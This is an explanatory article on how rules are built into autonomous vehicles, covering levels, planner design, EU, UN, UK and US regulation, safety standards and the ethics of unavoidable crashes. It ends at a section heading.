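# What autonomous vehicles must be programmed to do, and how they have failed

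## What is an autonomous vehicle, and where can a rule be programmed into it?

An autonomous vehicle can do all of the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions, with no human ready to take over. The hardware and software that do the driving make up its automated driving system (ADS). Most autonomous vehicles in service in late 2026 are taxis, often called robotaxis, and they carry passengers in the United States, China and the Gulf.

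Human drivers decide most things by habit, such as how much room to give a bicycle, whether to cross a solid line to get around a stopped van, and how hard to brake for a dog. For an autonomous vehicle, people have to make these decisions in advance. Engineers make some of them in code and companies make others in policy, within limits that lawmakers and regulators set. The same rule can have quite different effects depending on where in the system its makers put it.

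### Levels, domains and safe stops

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 based on how the work is divided between human and machine, not on how well the machine drives.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest |
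| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch constantly and correct errors |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and stops safely by itself | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Only Levels 4 and 5 meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle, and no Level 5 vehicle is in service. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, classes its system as Level 4, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. A private car that steers itself while its owner watches the road is Level 2, whatever its maker calls the feature.

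A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds for which engineers designed it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, adds time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. Permits often set similar limits. California's first permit for testing with nobody in the driver's seat, issued to Waymo in 2018, covered day and night driving within a mapped area, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

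If a vehicle develops a fault, or meets fog thicker than its domain allows, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle might pull in to the kerb or stop in its lane, and one can remove much more risk than the other.

### Who runs vehicles without a driver

Waymo's fleet size is the easiest to establish. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles in November. A month earlier, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave a figure of 4,000 and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The service runs in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides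 in 2025. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to a spokesperson quoted by FutureSearch, a forecasting site.

Using state data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September and found that Waymo's vehicles drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. On those miles, a driving rule can protect only people outside the vehicle.

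Tesla's numbers are much less reliable. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports a fleet of more than 1,300 in December 2026, based on a tracking site that combines public data with reports from volunteers. But some Tesla taxis have carried a human monitor ready to step in, which means they were not operating as autonomous vehicles. The count does not separate these from driverless cars, and Kothari could not tell whether Tesla's 10 million miles include supervised driving. Fleet size can also overstate how many cars are in use. Lambert's *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (2026) found only eight cars at work in Austin over seven days in September. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, operates in Austin and Dallas. A third American company, Amazon's Zoox, carries passengers in a purpose-built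 vehicle in Las Vegas and San Francisco, on a smaller scale than Waymo.

In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, and Pony.ai and WeRide also operate driverless taxis. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results, says Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026, including test sites, and that its vehicles drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. That is about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo was covering about 6 million driverless miles a week in late November, according to FutureSearch. Baidu's total may include trips with staff aboard. Apollo Go takes orders for fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, and was still testing in London and Hong Kong.

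### One overtaking manoeuvre, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. A cyclist is riding near the kerb 40 metres ahead at 18 km/h. A car is approaching in the opposite lane, 125 metres away, at 50 km/h.

An autonomous vehicle first senses its surroundings. Cameras capture colour and shape, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Object recognition software then turns the readings into a list of objects. One entry might be "cyclist, 40 metres ahead, 5 metres per second, 97 per cent confidence". Prediction software estimates several things each object might do next and the probability of each. For example, the cyclist will probably ride straight ahead, but may swing out around a drain cover.

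The planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from these predictions. It divides the distance to the bicycle by the difference in speed to get a time to collision of 4.5 seconds. The oncoming car, closing at 100 km/h, will arrive in the same 4.5 seconds, so all three would be abreast. If the cyclist's elbow is 1.1 metres from the kerb and the robotaxi is 2.1 metres wide, leaving a gap of 1.5 metres would put the robotaxi's far side 4.7 metres from the kerb. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, that is 1.2 metres over the centre line, in the path of the oncoming car. The robotaxi also can't finish overtaking before the car arrives, because it would need 5.6 seconds to gain the roughly 50 metres on the bicycle required to pass and pull in. The planner therefore picks a path that slows behind the bicycle and overtakes later.

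Control software converts that path into brake pressure and steering angle, and the whole cycle repeats many times a second. The European Commission separates operational functions, which work over milliseconds, from tactical ones such as overtaking, which work over seconds. Leaving room for a cyclist is a tactical function, but if the cyclist wobbles, the vehicle's response becomes operational.

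This arrangement of separate stages is called a modular design. Engineers can inspect the data passed between stages, so after a close pass they can find out whether the software missed the cyclist, predicted the wrong movement or chose a poor path. However, a mistake in an early stage carries into later ones. If object recognition labels the cyclist as a pedestrian, the prediction stage will predict movement at walking pace, and the planner will choose a path based on the wrong predicted position.

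In an end-to-end design, one neural network, trained on large numbers of driving recordings, maps sensor data directly to a path. It can use cues that a list of objects leaves out, such as a glance over the shoulder before a turn. But the network may contain nothing that corresponds to "cyclist" or "1.5 metres", which makes a fault hard to trace and a rule hard to insert. Tesla describes its software as end-to-end. Waymo has described a design in between, in which large neural networks propose paths and a separate layer of software checks them.

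### Five places for "leave room for cyclists"

A company that wants its vehicles to leave a 1.5-metre gap has five options. It can write a hard constraint into the planner, add a penalty to the planner's cost function, choose the examples and rewards used in training, limit where and when the vehicles run, or give instructions to remote staff.

With a hard constraint, the planner discards every path that passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, however much time the path would save. An auditor can read the limit in the code, and a bystander with a camera can test it, since one pass at 1.2 metres shows that something has failed. But the guarantee depends on accurate perception. If the software can misplace a cyclist by 20 centimetres, the engineers must set the limit at 1.7 metres to be sure of 1.5, and if it fails to recognise the cyclist, the constraint never applies. The constraint can also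 make a robotaxi wait indefinitely behind a cyclist who has stopped to talk on a narrow street. And when a cyclist swerves towards the car, there may be no path that satisfies the constraint, so the engineers need a second rule for choosing among paths that violate it.

A cost function avoids that deadlock by giving each possible path a score, and the planner takes the path with the lowest. A very simple one might be:

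cost = delay in seconds + *w* × (shortfall from 1.5 metres)²

Here *w* is a weight that the engineers choose. Suppose the oncoming driver keeps far enough over that the robotaxi could pass 0.9 metres from the cyclist, a shortfall of 0.6 metres, and that waiting would take three seconds. If *w* is 5, passing scores 1.8 and waiting scores 3, so the robotaxi passes. If *w* is 10, passing scores 3.6, so the robotaxi waits. The method can handle awkward streets and accept a small shortfall to avoid a head-on crash. However, it trades the cyclist's space against seconds of delay, and real cost functions contain many more terms, any of which can change the result. One close pass no longer proves a fault, so an outsider has to measure many passes and study their distribution. Official documents may not help much, because the European Commission asks manufacturers for an outline of the software architecture,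 and a block diagram would not reveal *w*.

Training is the natural place for the rule in an end-to-end system. Engineers can remove recordings in which human drivers pass too close, add recordings of patient drivers, or run the network in simulation and subtract reward whenever the gap falls below 1.5 metres. A network trained this way may learn things that nobody wrote down, such as giving extra room to a child or to a rider in a strong crosswind. It may also learn never to overtake, if the penalty for close passes is large and the penalty for delay is small. Outsiders have the least evidence that this kind of system follows the rule, because no line of code contains it and good behaviour on a thousand ordinary roads is weak evidence about an unusual one. Each retraining can change the behaviour, which then has to be measured again. A company can recover some certainty by adding a hard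 constraint that checks the network's proposed path, but the check needs its own reliable way to detect cyclists.

A rule can limit where and when a vehicle runs without changing how it drives. For example, a company could keep its fleet off narrow roads with heavy cycle traffic during rush hour. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo vehicles had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, among other incidents, as Paoletto reported. The DMV wrote the restriction into Waymo's permit, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV did not need to know which part of the software had gone wrong to impose the ban. New California rules also allow temporary limits. Emergency officials can declare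 a zone that autonomous vehicles must leave or stay out of, as Sierra Daily News reported, and fleets have two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

A limit on where a vehicle may drive is the easiest form of the rule to check. CBS News has published the DMV's map of where Waymo may operate, and anyone can compare a vehicle's position with it. But people on the excluded roads lose the service, and cyclists on other roads get no more room than before.

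The last place for a rule is remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere sends a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. In the overtaking example, 4.5 seconds is too little time for a person to grasp the scene and reply. Remote assistance suits a vehicle that has already stopped, perhaps behind the cyclist who is talking. The European Commission allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes at a standstill, so a company could tell its staff to confirm only when they can see 1.5 metres of clear space. The company could change that instruction overnight without new software, and staff can use common sense in cases that the engineers never considered.

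The rule then depends on a person applying it correctly each time. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, the NTSB found. A bystander would have seen the vehicle pass the bus, but not that a person had answered the prompt. If the company released its instructions to staff, an outsider could read them, but would need the company's logs to learn whether staff had followed them.

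## What do laws and engineering standards require of the software?

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) before the maker can put the vehicle on the road. Britain also plans to require approval beforehand. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules meant to work under both systems.

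### The European Union's list of duties

Annex II of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what the software must do, mostly without numerical limits. In normal driving, the automated driving system must keep to safe speeds, leave appropriate distances, follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. It must recognise and respond to wheelchair users, lost cargo, road works, police officers and emergency vehicles, among others. It must also anticipate hazards, for example by slowing down where a pedestrian may step out from behind a van. One of the few numerical limits applies when passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts. The combined acceleration from braking, speeding up and cornering may then not exceed 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of gravity, unless traffic rules or an emergency require otherwise.

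In critical situations, the ADS must brake or steer to avoid every "reasonably foreseeable" collision and reduce the risk from other collisions. It should account for how vulnerable the people around it are but may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), and the automated driving system (ADS) must detect the conditions that define them, including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light level and the state of the lane markings. The ADS must predict when the vehicle will leave the ODD and stop it at the limit. It must also diagnose its own faults. It may keep driving with a fault if it can do so safely. Otherwise it must stop and immediately warn passengers and other road users.

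For all these stops, the ADS should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place the traffic and road allow. From 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, which gives a driver behind some chance to react. A severe failure justifies harder braking. The vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

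Annex III, which tells authorities how to assess compliance, turns some of these duties into arithmetic. When another road user cuts into the vehicle's lane, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

ρ + τ/2 + *v*/(2β)

Here *v* is the closing speed and β is the hardest braking that the Commission assumes, 6 m/s² if the passengers wear seat belts. The vehicle takes ρ, 0.1 seconds, to start braking and τ, 0.3 seconds, to reach full force. Only half of τ counts as lost time, because the vehicle is already braking while the force builds. Suppose a robotaxi at 50 km/h is catching up with a cyclist riding at 18 km/h in a cycle lane, and the cyclist swerves out. The closing speed is 8.9 m/s, so the threshold is 0.99 seconds, or a gap of 8.8 metres. The robotaxi must not hit the cyclist if the gap is larger than that, whatever the environmental conditions,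 but the Commission accepts that a collision may happen if the gap is smaller. The duty also lapses if the cyclist was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before swerving.

The Commission requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h, in town or country, to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses the road at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

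To get approval, the manufacturer must pass such tests and also show that its vehicle creates no "unreasonable risk", which the Commission defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable service. The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria. In a footnote, the Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation, but it allows other measures. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it manages safety properly throughout the organisation. The authority makes spot checks, drives the vehicle on a track and on real roads, and injects artificial faults to see how the software reacts. Simulation can add to the physical tests but can't replace them.

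Approval of one version of the software would mean little if later versions drove differently. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), a comparison of American rules, criticises one-time approvals in general for this reason. The EU addresses the problem partly by requiring the vehicle to log each collision, emergency manoeuvre, minimal-risk stop and input from a remote operator, along with the software version running at the time.

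The version of the regulation consolidated on 24 March 2026 left these duties unchanged. The amending act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It adds an annex that limits such a car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid colliding with anything in or crossing into its path, whether it is driving forward or backward. The cut-in formula, with its allowance for late swerves, does not apply to these cars. The amendment also rewrites some definitions, and now distinguishes operational from tactical functions by the task they perform instead of by whether they work in milliseconds or seconds.

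The amendment's main commercial effect is on how many driverless vehicles makers can register. Since 2022, they have relied on a small-series scheme that caps each type at 1,500 registrations a year across the European Union. The Commission has begun to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, but it still applies to robotaxis. At 1,500 a year, Waymo would need three years to register a fleet the size of its American one as a single type.

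### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted one set of requirements for self-driving cars in two votes, because the world's car markets are covered by two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU, Japan and Britain, accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, were among 13 countries that voted for the global technical regulation, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

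Both texts require a manufacturer to do four main things. It must run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding, recording and fixing hazards over the life of the ADS. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulations are credible. It must write a safety case. Once the vehicles are in service, it must monitor them and report on their performance, using data the vehicles store.

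A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts it with a single bright-line measure of performance. An argument is needed because some duties that regulators write, such as "Do not disrupt the flow of traffic", have no pass or fail result, unlike "Do not hit a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls such duties "soft" requirements. To meet one, the manufacturer has to show how its system responds in the relevant scenarios and argue, with quantified evidence, that the response is good enough.

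The new rules lean towards this second approach. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, reports a co-chair of the drafting group telling the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. By contrast, their predecessor, UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for Level 3 driving on motorways, contains two mathematical models of a driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models sort certain motorway situations into preventable and unpreventable ones, and that the system must avoid a crash in the preventable ones.

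As of December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185, which sets the new global rules for driverless vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. Those who took part in the June vote were unanimously in favour. Two published reports gave earlier dates that do not fit this procedure. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly a month, and *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gave late July 2026.

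The vote itself established the global technical regulation, with no waiting period, under a procedure described in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. But the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Each party should start that process, and must explain in writing if it finds it can't adopt the text.

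Authorities will probably begin applying Regulation No. 185 before they have official guidance on interpreting it. The forum will not consider adopting the guidance until March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Work on a second phase has also begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

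### Britain's careful and competent driver

Both UN texts measure the ADS against a competent and careful human driver, and Britain has put the same standard into statute. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, set out draft principles for a consultation that closed in September.

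A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Law Commissions of England and Scotland had considered two other standards, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault and one who is merely safer than average. The Scottish Law Commission noted that some of the people they consulted thought all three too low. The department rejected a standard above careful and competent because nobody had defined one. When it asked people to describe a driver who met a higher standard, many listed behaviour that others had listed for the careful and competent driver. It also feared that a stricter British rule would depart from the UN's and delay the vehicles, which might save lives.

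The draft contains ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, above all those most at risk in a collision;
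8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory in which it operates.

Under the tenth, a company that argues its vehicles are safer than people must compare them with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in places like those where the vehicles will run. For example, comparing results from Phoenix with those of all American drivers would not be enough.

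None of the principles sets a numerical target, although some respondents had asked for one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department refused, saying that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that risk varies between types of road, and that police collision records are unreliable in some regions. It added that collision figures would arrive too late for the minister to use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

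The EU's suggested figure of fewer than one death per ten million hours shows how large the first problem is. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet meets it, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 mph. Waymo's fleet, at its present pace, would take nearly two years to drive that far, and a new entrant with fifty cars could not do so before approval. Collisions without deaths are more common, so a developer could measure their rate sooner, but the department's other objections still apply.

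The department therefore chose to judge behaviour. The agencies that run British driving tests and approve vehicles have adapted the driving examiner's framework to automated vehicles. For its work on automated lane-keeping, their Dutch counterpart, the RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both methods suit faults that show up in a few hours of driving, such as poor lane discipline or late braking. They are much less suited to failures that occur once in a million miles. The Act leaves those failures to later supervision, which includes an annual report on the fleet's performance, powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and independent investigations.

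### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer can sell a new model without federal approval once it certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* points out that these standards do not explicitly address driverless systems. They mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, so a car can meet all of them and still drive badly. NHTSA's review of how 81 of the standards could apply to unusual designs helps manufacturers of vehicles without steering wheels, but it doesn't add a test of how the software drives.

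NHTSA regulates the software through crash reports and recalls, after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021, it has required companies, under a standing order, to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 assistance. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue the reporting for three more years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. NHTSA uses the reports to decide where to look for defects. If it suspects one, it can open an investigation and demand records.

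When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, the law requires it to file a recall, which is a formal notice to NHTSA of the defect and its remedy. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually new software, which the company can send to every vehicle without calling any in.

NHTSA can act on a defect even when the vehicle breaks no federal standard. Repeatedly driving past school buses can be a defect, for example, though no federal standard mentions school buses. This lets NHTSA act on behaviour that nobody foresaw, whereas European authorities can refuse approval only for problems they thought to check for. But someone usually has to encounter the behaviour on a public road first. The company also learns what counts as unsafe only case by case, so a cautious developer has little guidance on what to design for.

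States fill part of the gap, since they control who may operate on their roads. California used that power when it took Waymo off the freeways.

The United States could move closer to the European model by adopting the UN text, which would introduce a safety case requirement. NHTSA asked for comments on that text in January 2026, including on conflicts with the federal standards. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents state officials, supported the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

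China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

### One hazard under three engineering standards

Laws give little guidance on how engineers should find hazards, so companies turn to industry standards. Three matter most here, and an example helps show which part of the problem each one covers. A robotaxi is driving west at 50 km/h on a winter afternoon. The low sun has washed out the front camera's image, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead.

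ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers faults. Suppose the image is white because the camera's exposure-control chip has failed. Under ISO 26262, engineers should have listed that failure in advance and rated the hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, and whether a driver could correct it. A robotaxi has no driver, which raises the rating. Ratings run from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. The engineers then set a safety goal, such as "never continue at speed on a frozen image", and trace it to specific requirements and tests, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes. One requirement might be that the software detects the failure within a tenth of a second and switches to another sensor.

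ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from the system's limits or from foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera may work exactly as its maker intended and still fail to detect a pedestrian. The European Commission also distinguishes these hazards from malfunctions, and its examples of critical scenarios include low sun glaring into cameras. Engineers working to ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, estimate how often they occur and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable.

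The engineers could add radar or lidar, which don't rely on a camera image, exclude west-facing roads at sunset from the ODD, or make the vehicle slow down. Under the Commission's braking assumptions, a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h needs 19.5 metres to stop. If glare prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian until the pedestrian is 12 metres away, the vehicle must travel no faster than 38 km/h to stop in time. Calculating that speed is simple once the engineers know the detection distance. Under ISO 21448, they also have the harder job of searching for conditions that nobody has thought of yet, and they can't prove that they have found them all.

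UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case that combines this work into one argument. The top claim might be that low sun does not create an unreasonable risk to pedestrians. Below it come narrower claims, for instance that the software recognises glare, that lidar detects pedestrians when the camera can't, and that the two rarely fail together. Each claim needs evidence, and an assessor independent of the development team checks whether the argument holds. The standard has long lists of things the case must address, which makes it harder to forget a hazard. The company must also track measurements in service that would show if the argument is wrong. If, in the hour before sunset, vehicles detected pedestrians later than the case assumed, the company would have to revise the case. UL 4600 does not specify how many late detections are too many.

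### Who sets the bar?

That missing number is the main objection to rules built on process. A company can follow every procedure, write an orderly safety case, and still choose a lenient definition of "safe". The EU lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. In its draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, UNECE asks them to explain how they apply the standard of the competent and careful driver, and presumes no approach to be better than another. Suppose one company assumes a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another assumes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the second driver travels 10.4 metres further before braking. The second company could then classify a collision as unavoidable when the first would have to prevent it, and both could call their driver competent and careful.

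Under Europe's new annex on valet parking, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. In a car park, this specification could determine whether the system has to detect a crawling child.

Those who favour process reply that companies can game fixed tests. Volkswagen did so with diesel emissions, using software that detected the laboratory test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Even without cheating, engineers under pressure will tune the software to the published test. If that test uses a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, the car may be worse at avoiding a child running at 10 km/h. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly, and no list of them could cover every situation that a fleet meets in a year. A safety case at least obliges the company to look for hazards that the regulator has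 missed.

Both complaints are sound, but they need different remedies. Regulators can discourage gaming by varying the tests, because a company that doesn't know which pedestrian scenario it will face has to prepare for all of them. European authorities can already check any requirement in Annex II with their own tests. For valet parking, they also set the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

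Lenient standards that manufacturers set for themselves are harder to fix, because outsiders can't see them. In the EU, the detailed hazard analysis stays with the manufacturer, and only the approval authority may inspect it. Effective review therefore depends on whether that authority has the staff and the will to challenge a company that knows the system far better. Under the 1958 agreement on mutual recognition, a manufacturer can apply to the authority it expects to be easiest, and the other countries must accept the result. Monitoring in service should eventually expose a weak approval, but only after people have shared the road with the vehicle.

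Regulators could narrow the gap while keeping the safety case. UN Regulation 157 already specifies how a model driver behaves in a few motorway situations, and the EU's cut-in formula does something similar for a braking vehicle. If regulators also published figures for reaction time and braking in common urban situations, every company would have the same minimum to meet. Companies would then have to use the safety case to address situations that no formula covers, such as the pedestrian in the low sun.

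## Whom may the car endanger when a collision cannot be avoided?

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when three pedestrians walk out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead. Even if it braked as hard as the European Commission assumes, it would reach them at about 34 km/h. An oncoming lorry blocks the left, and one person is standing on the pavement to the right.

In a dilemma case, often called a trolley problem, every action available to the car is likely to hurt someone. If the car can swerve onto an empty pavement, it does not face a dilemma. For the car to have a real choice, the actions must also differ in who gets hurt, and the harms must be comparable, which rules out a choice between hitting a person and hitting a fence. The software must have this information early enough to act on it, and detecting pedestrians a fifth of a second before impact is too late.

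Slower driving removes many such cases, and how much to slow down beside a parked van is a question about risk in ordinary driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the German transport minister, put prevention first. It wanted designers to use every technical means, from restricting where a vehicle runs to improving its brakes, so that the vehicle never has to choose between "two evils". But the panel accepted that technology could not yet prevent every crash, so engineers still have to decide what the car does at 12 metres.

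### Six answers

A planner can compare paths by adding up the harm it expects each one to do to everybody nearby:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the car hits a particular person, and *h* is how badly it would hurt them. Most positions in the debate amount to using, altering or rejecting this sum.

The simplest position is to minimise total harm. If people didn't know which of the four pedestrians they would be, they would have good reason to agree to this, because three of the four are in the car's path if it brakes in its lane, and only one is if it mounts the pavement. The German panel considered a version of this argument. Before anyone knows who will be sacrificed, a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later sacrifices. But the benefit isn't equal, because someone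 who usually walks alone gains less from such a program than someone who walks in a group, and may even be worse off.

The lowest sum doesn't always mean the fewest people, either. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that swerves can't brake as hard and would hit the person on the pavement at a higher speed. If, to use invented figures, the car has an 80 per cent chance of hitting each person in its path, and an impact kills 10 per cent of people at 34 km/h and 35 per cent at the higher speed, then braking towards the three causes 0.24 expected deaths and swerving towards the one causes 0.28. A planner that only counted people would therefore choose the more harmful option and swerve.

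Others hold that the car must never redirect harm onto someone who was not already at risk. In planning terms, this is a hard constraint that rules out swerving onto the pavement, however many people that would save. One of the 46 specialists interviewed for *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) compared the swerve to killing a healthy patient and using the organs to save ten others, which medicine forbids. German constitutional law supports a similar view. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether the state may shoot down a hijacked airliner, and the panel concluded from the judgment that sacrificing innocent people to save others reduces them to mere instruments.

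The philosophers behind the trolley problem give this view less support than one might expect. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) retraces their argument. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must hit either five workers or one. She held that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help, but the driver will break a duty not to harm on either track, and so may steer towards the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the decision to a bystander at the points, who would be letting the five die by doing nothing. Most people still think that the bystander may divert the tram, but that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop it. Both philosophers took these verdicts for granted and were trying to explain them, not to find out what a vehicle should do.

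Foot's distinction raises the question of whether a car company is more like the tram driver or the bystander. The company put the vehicle on the road and chose its speed, so it seems more like the driver. If so, letting the car continue into the three pedestrians counts as killing them, and "do not interfere" loses much of its appeal. But the person on the pavement can still object that they had no part in creating the danger.

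A car could also protect its occupants first, by giving them extra weight in the sum. The main argument for this is that people may refuse to buy autonomous vehicles that might sacrifice them. If these vehicles crash less than human drivers, the slower adoption could cause more deaths than sacrificing occupants would prevent in rare dilemmas. Several of the experts in the 2025 interviews objected that passengers accept a risk when they choose to ride, while a person walking beside the road has not made that choice.

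Any of these positions can be combined with a rule that the planner must ignore personal traits. It may consider how fast it would hit someone, but not whether that person is old, female or rich. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the German panel, bases this rule on human dignity in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The strongest objection is that some deaths are greater losses than others, because a child of eight loses more years than a person of eighty.

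When nothing else separates the options, choosing at random gives everyone the same chance. This seems fair when the choice is between two pedestrians. When the choice is between three people and one, a coin toss endangers two people on average, although the car could have endangered only one. Choosing at random would also make crashes harder to investigate, since a random swerve looks like a fault unless the car records how it made the choice. One of the experts recommended tossing a coin, but added that the technology should be stopped if it needed to do so more than very rarely.

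The last option is to brake hard in lane. Braking helps even when the software has misjudged the scene, and it keeps the car where other people expect it to be. A swerve relies on the software being right about the pavement as well as the road. This makes braking in lane a good default, but an engineer who adopts it has still decided in advance that the car will head for the three. The rule also needs an exception, because a car that never steered into empty space would hit people needlessly. A workable version would let the car steer only where there is good reason to believe the space is clear.

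### What the public approves of, and what it would buy

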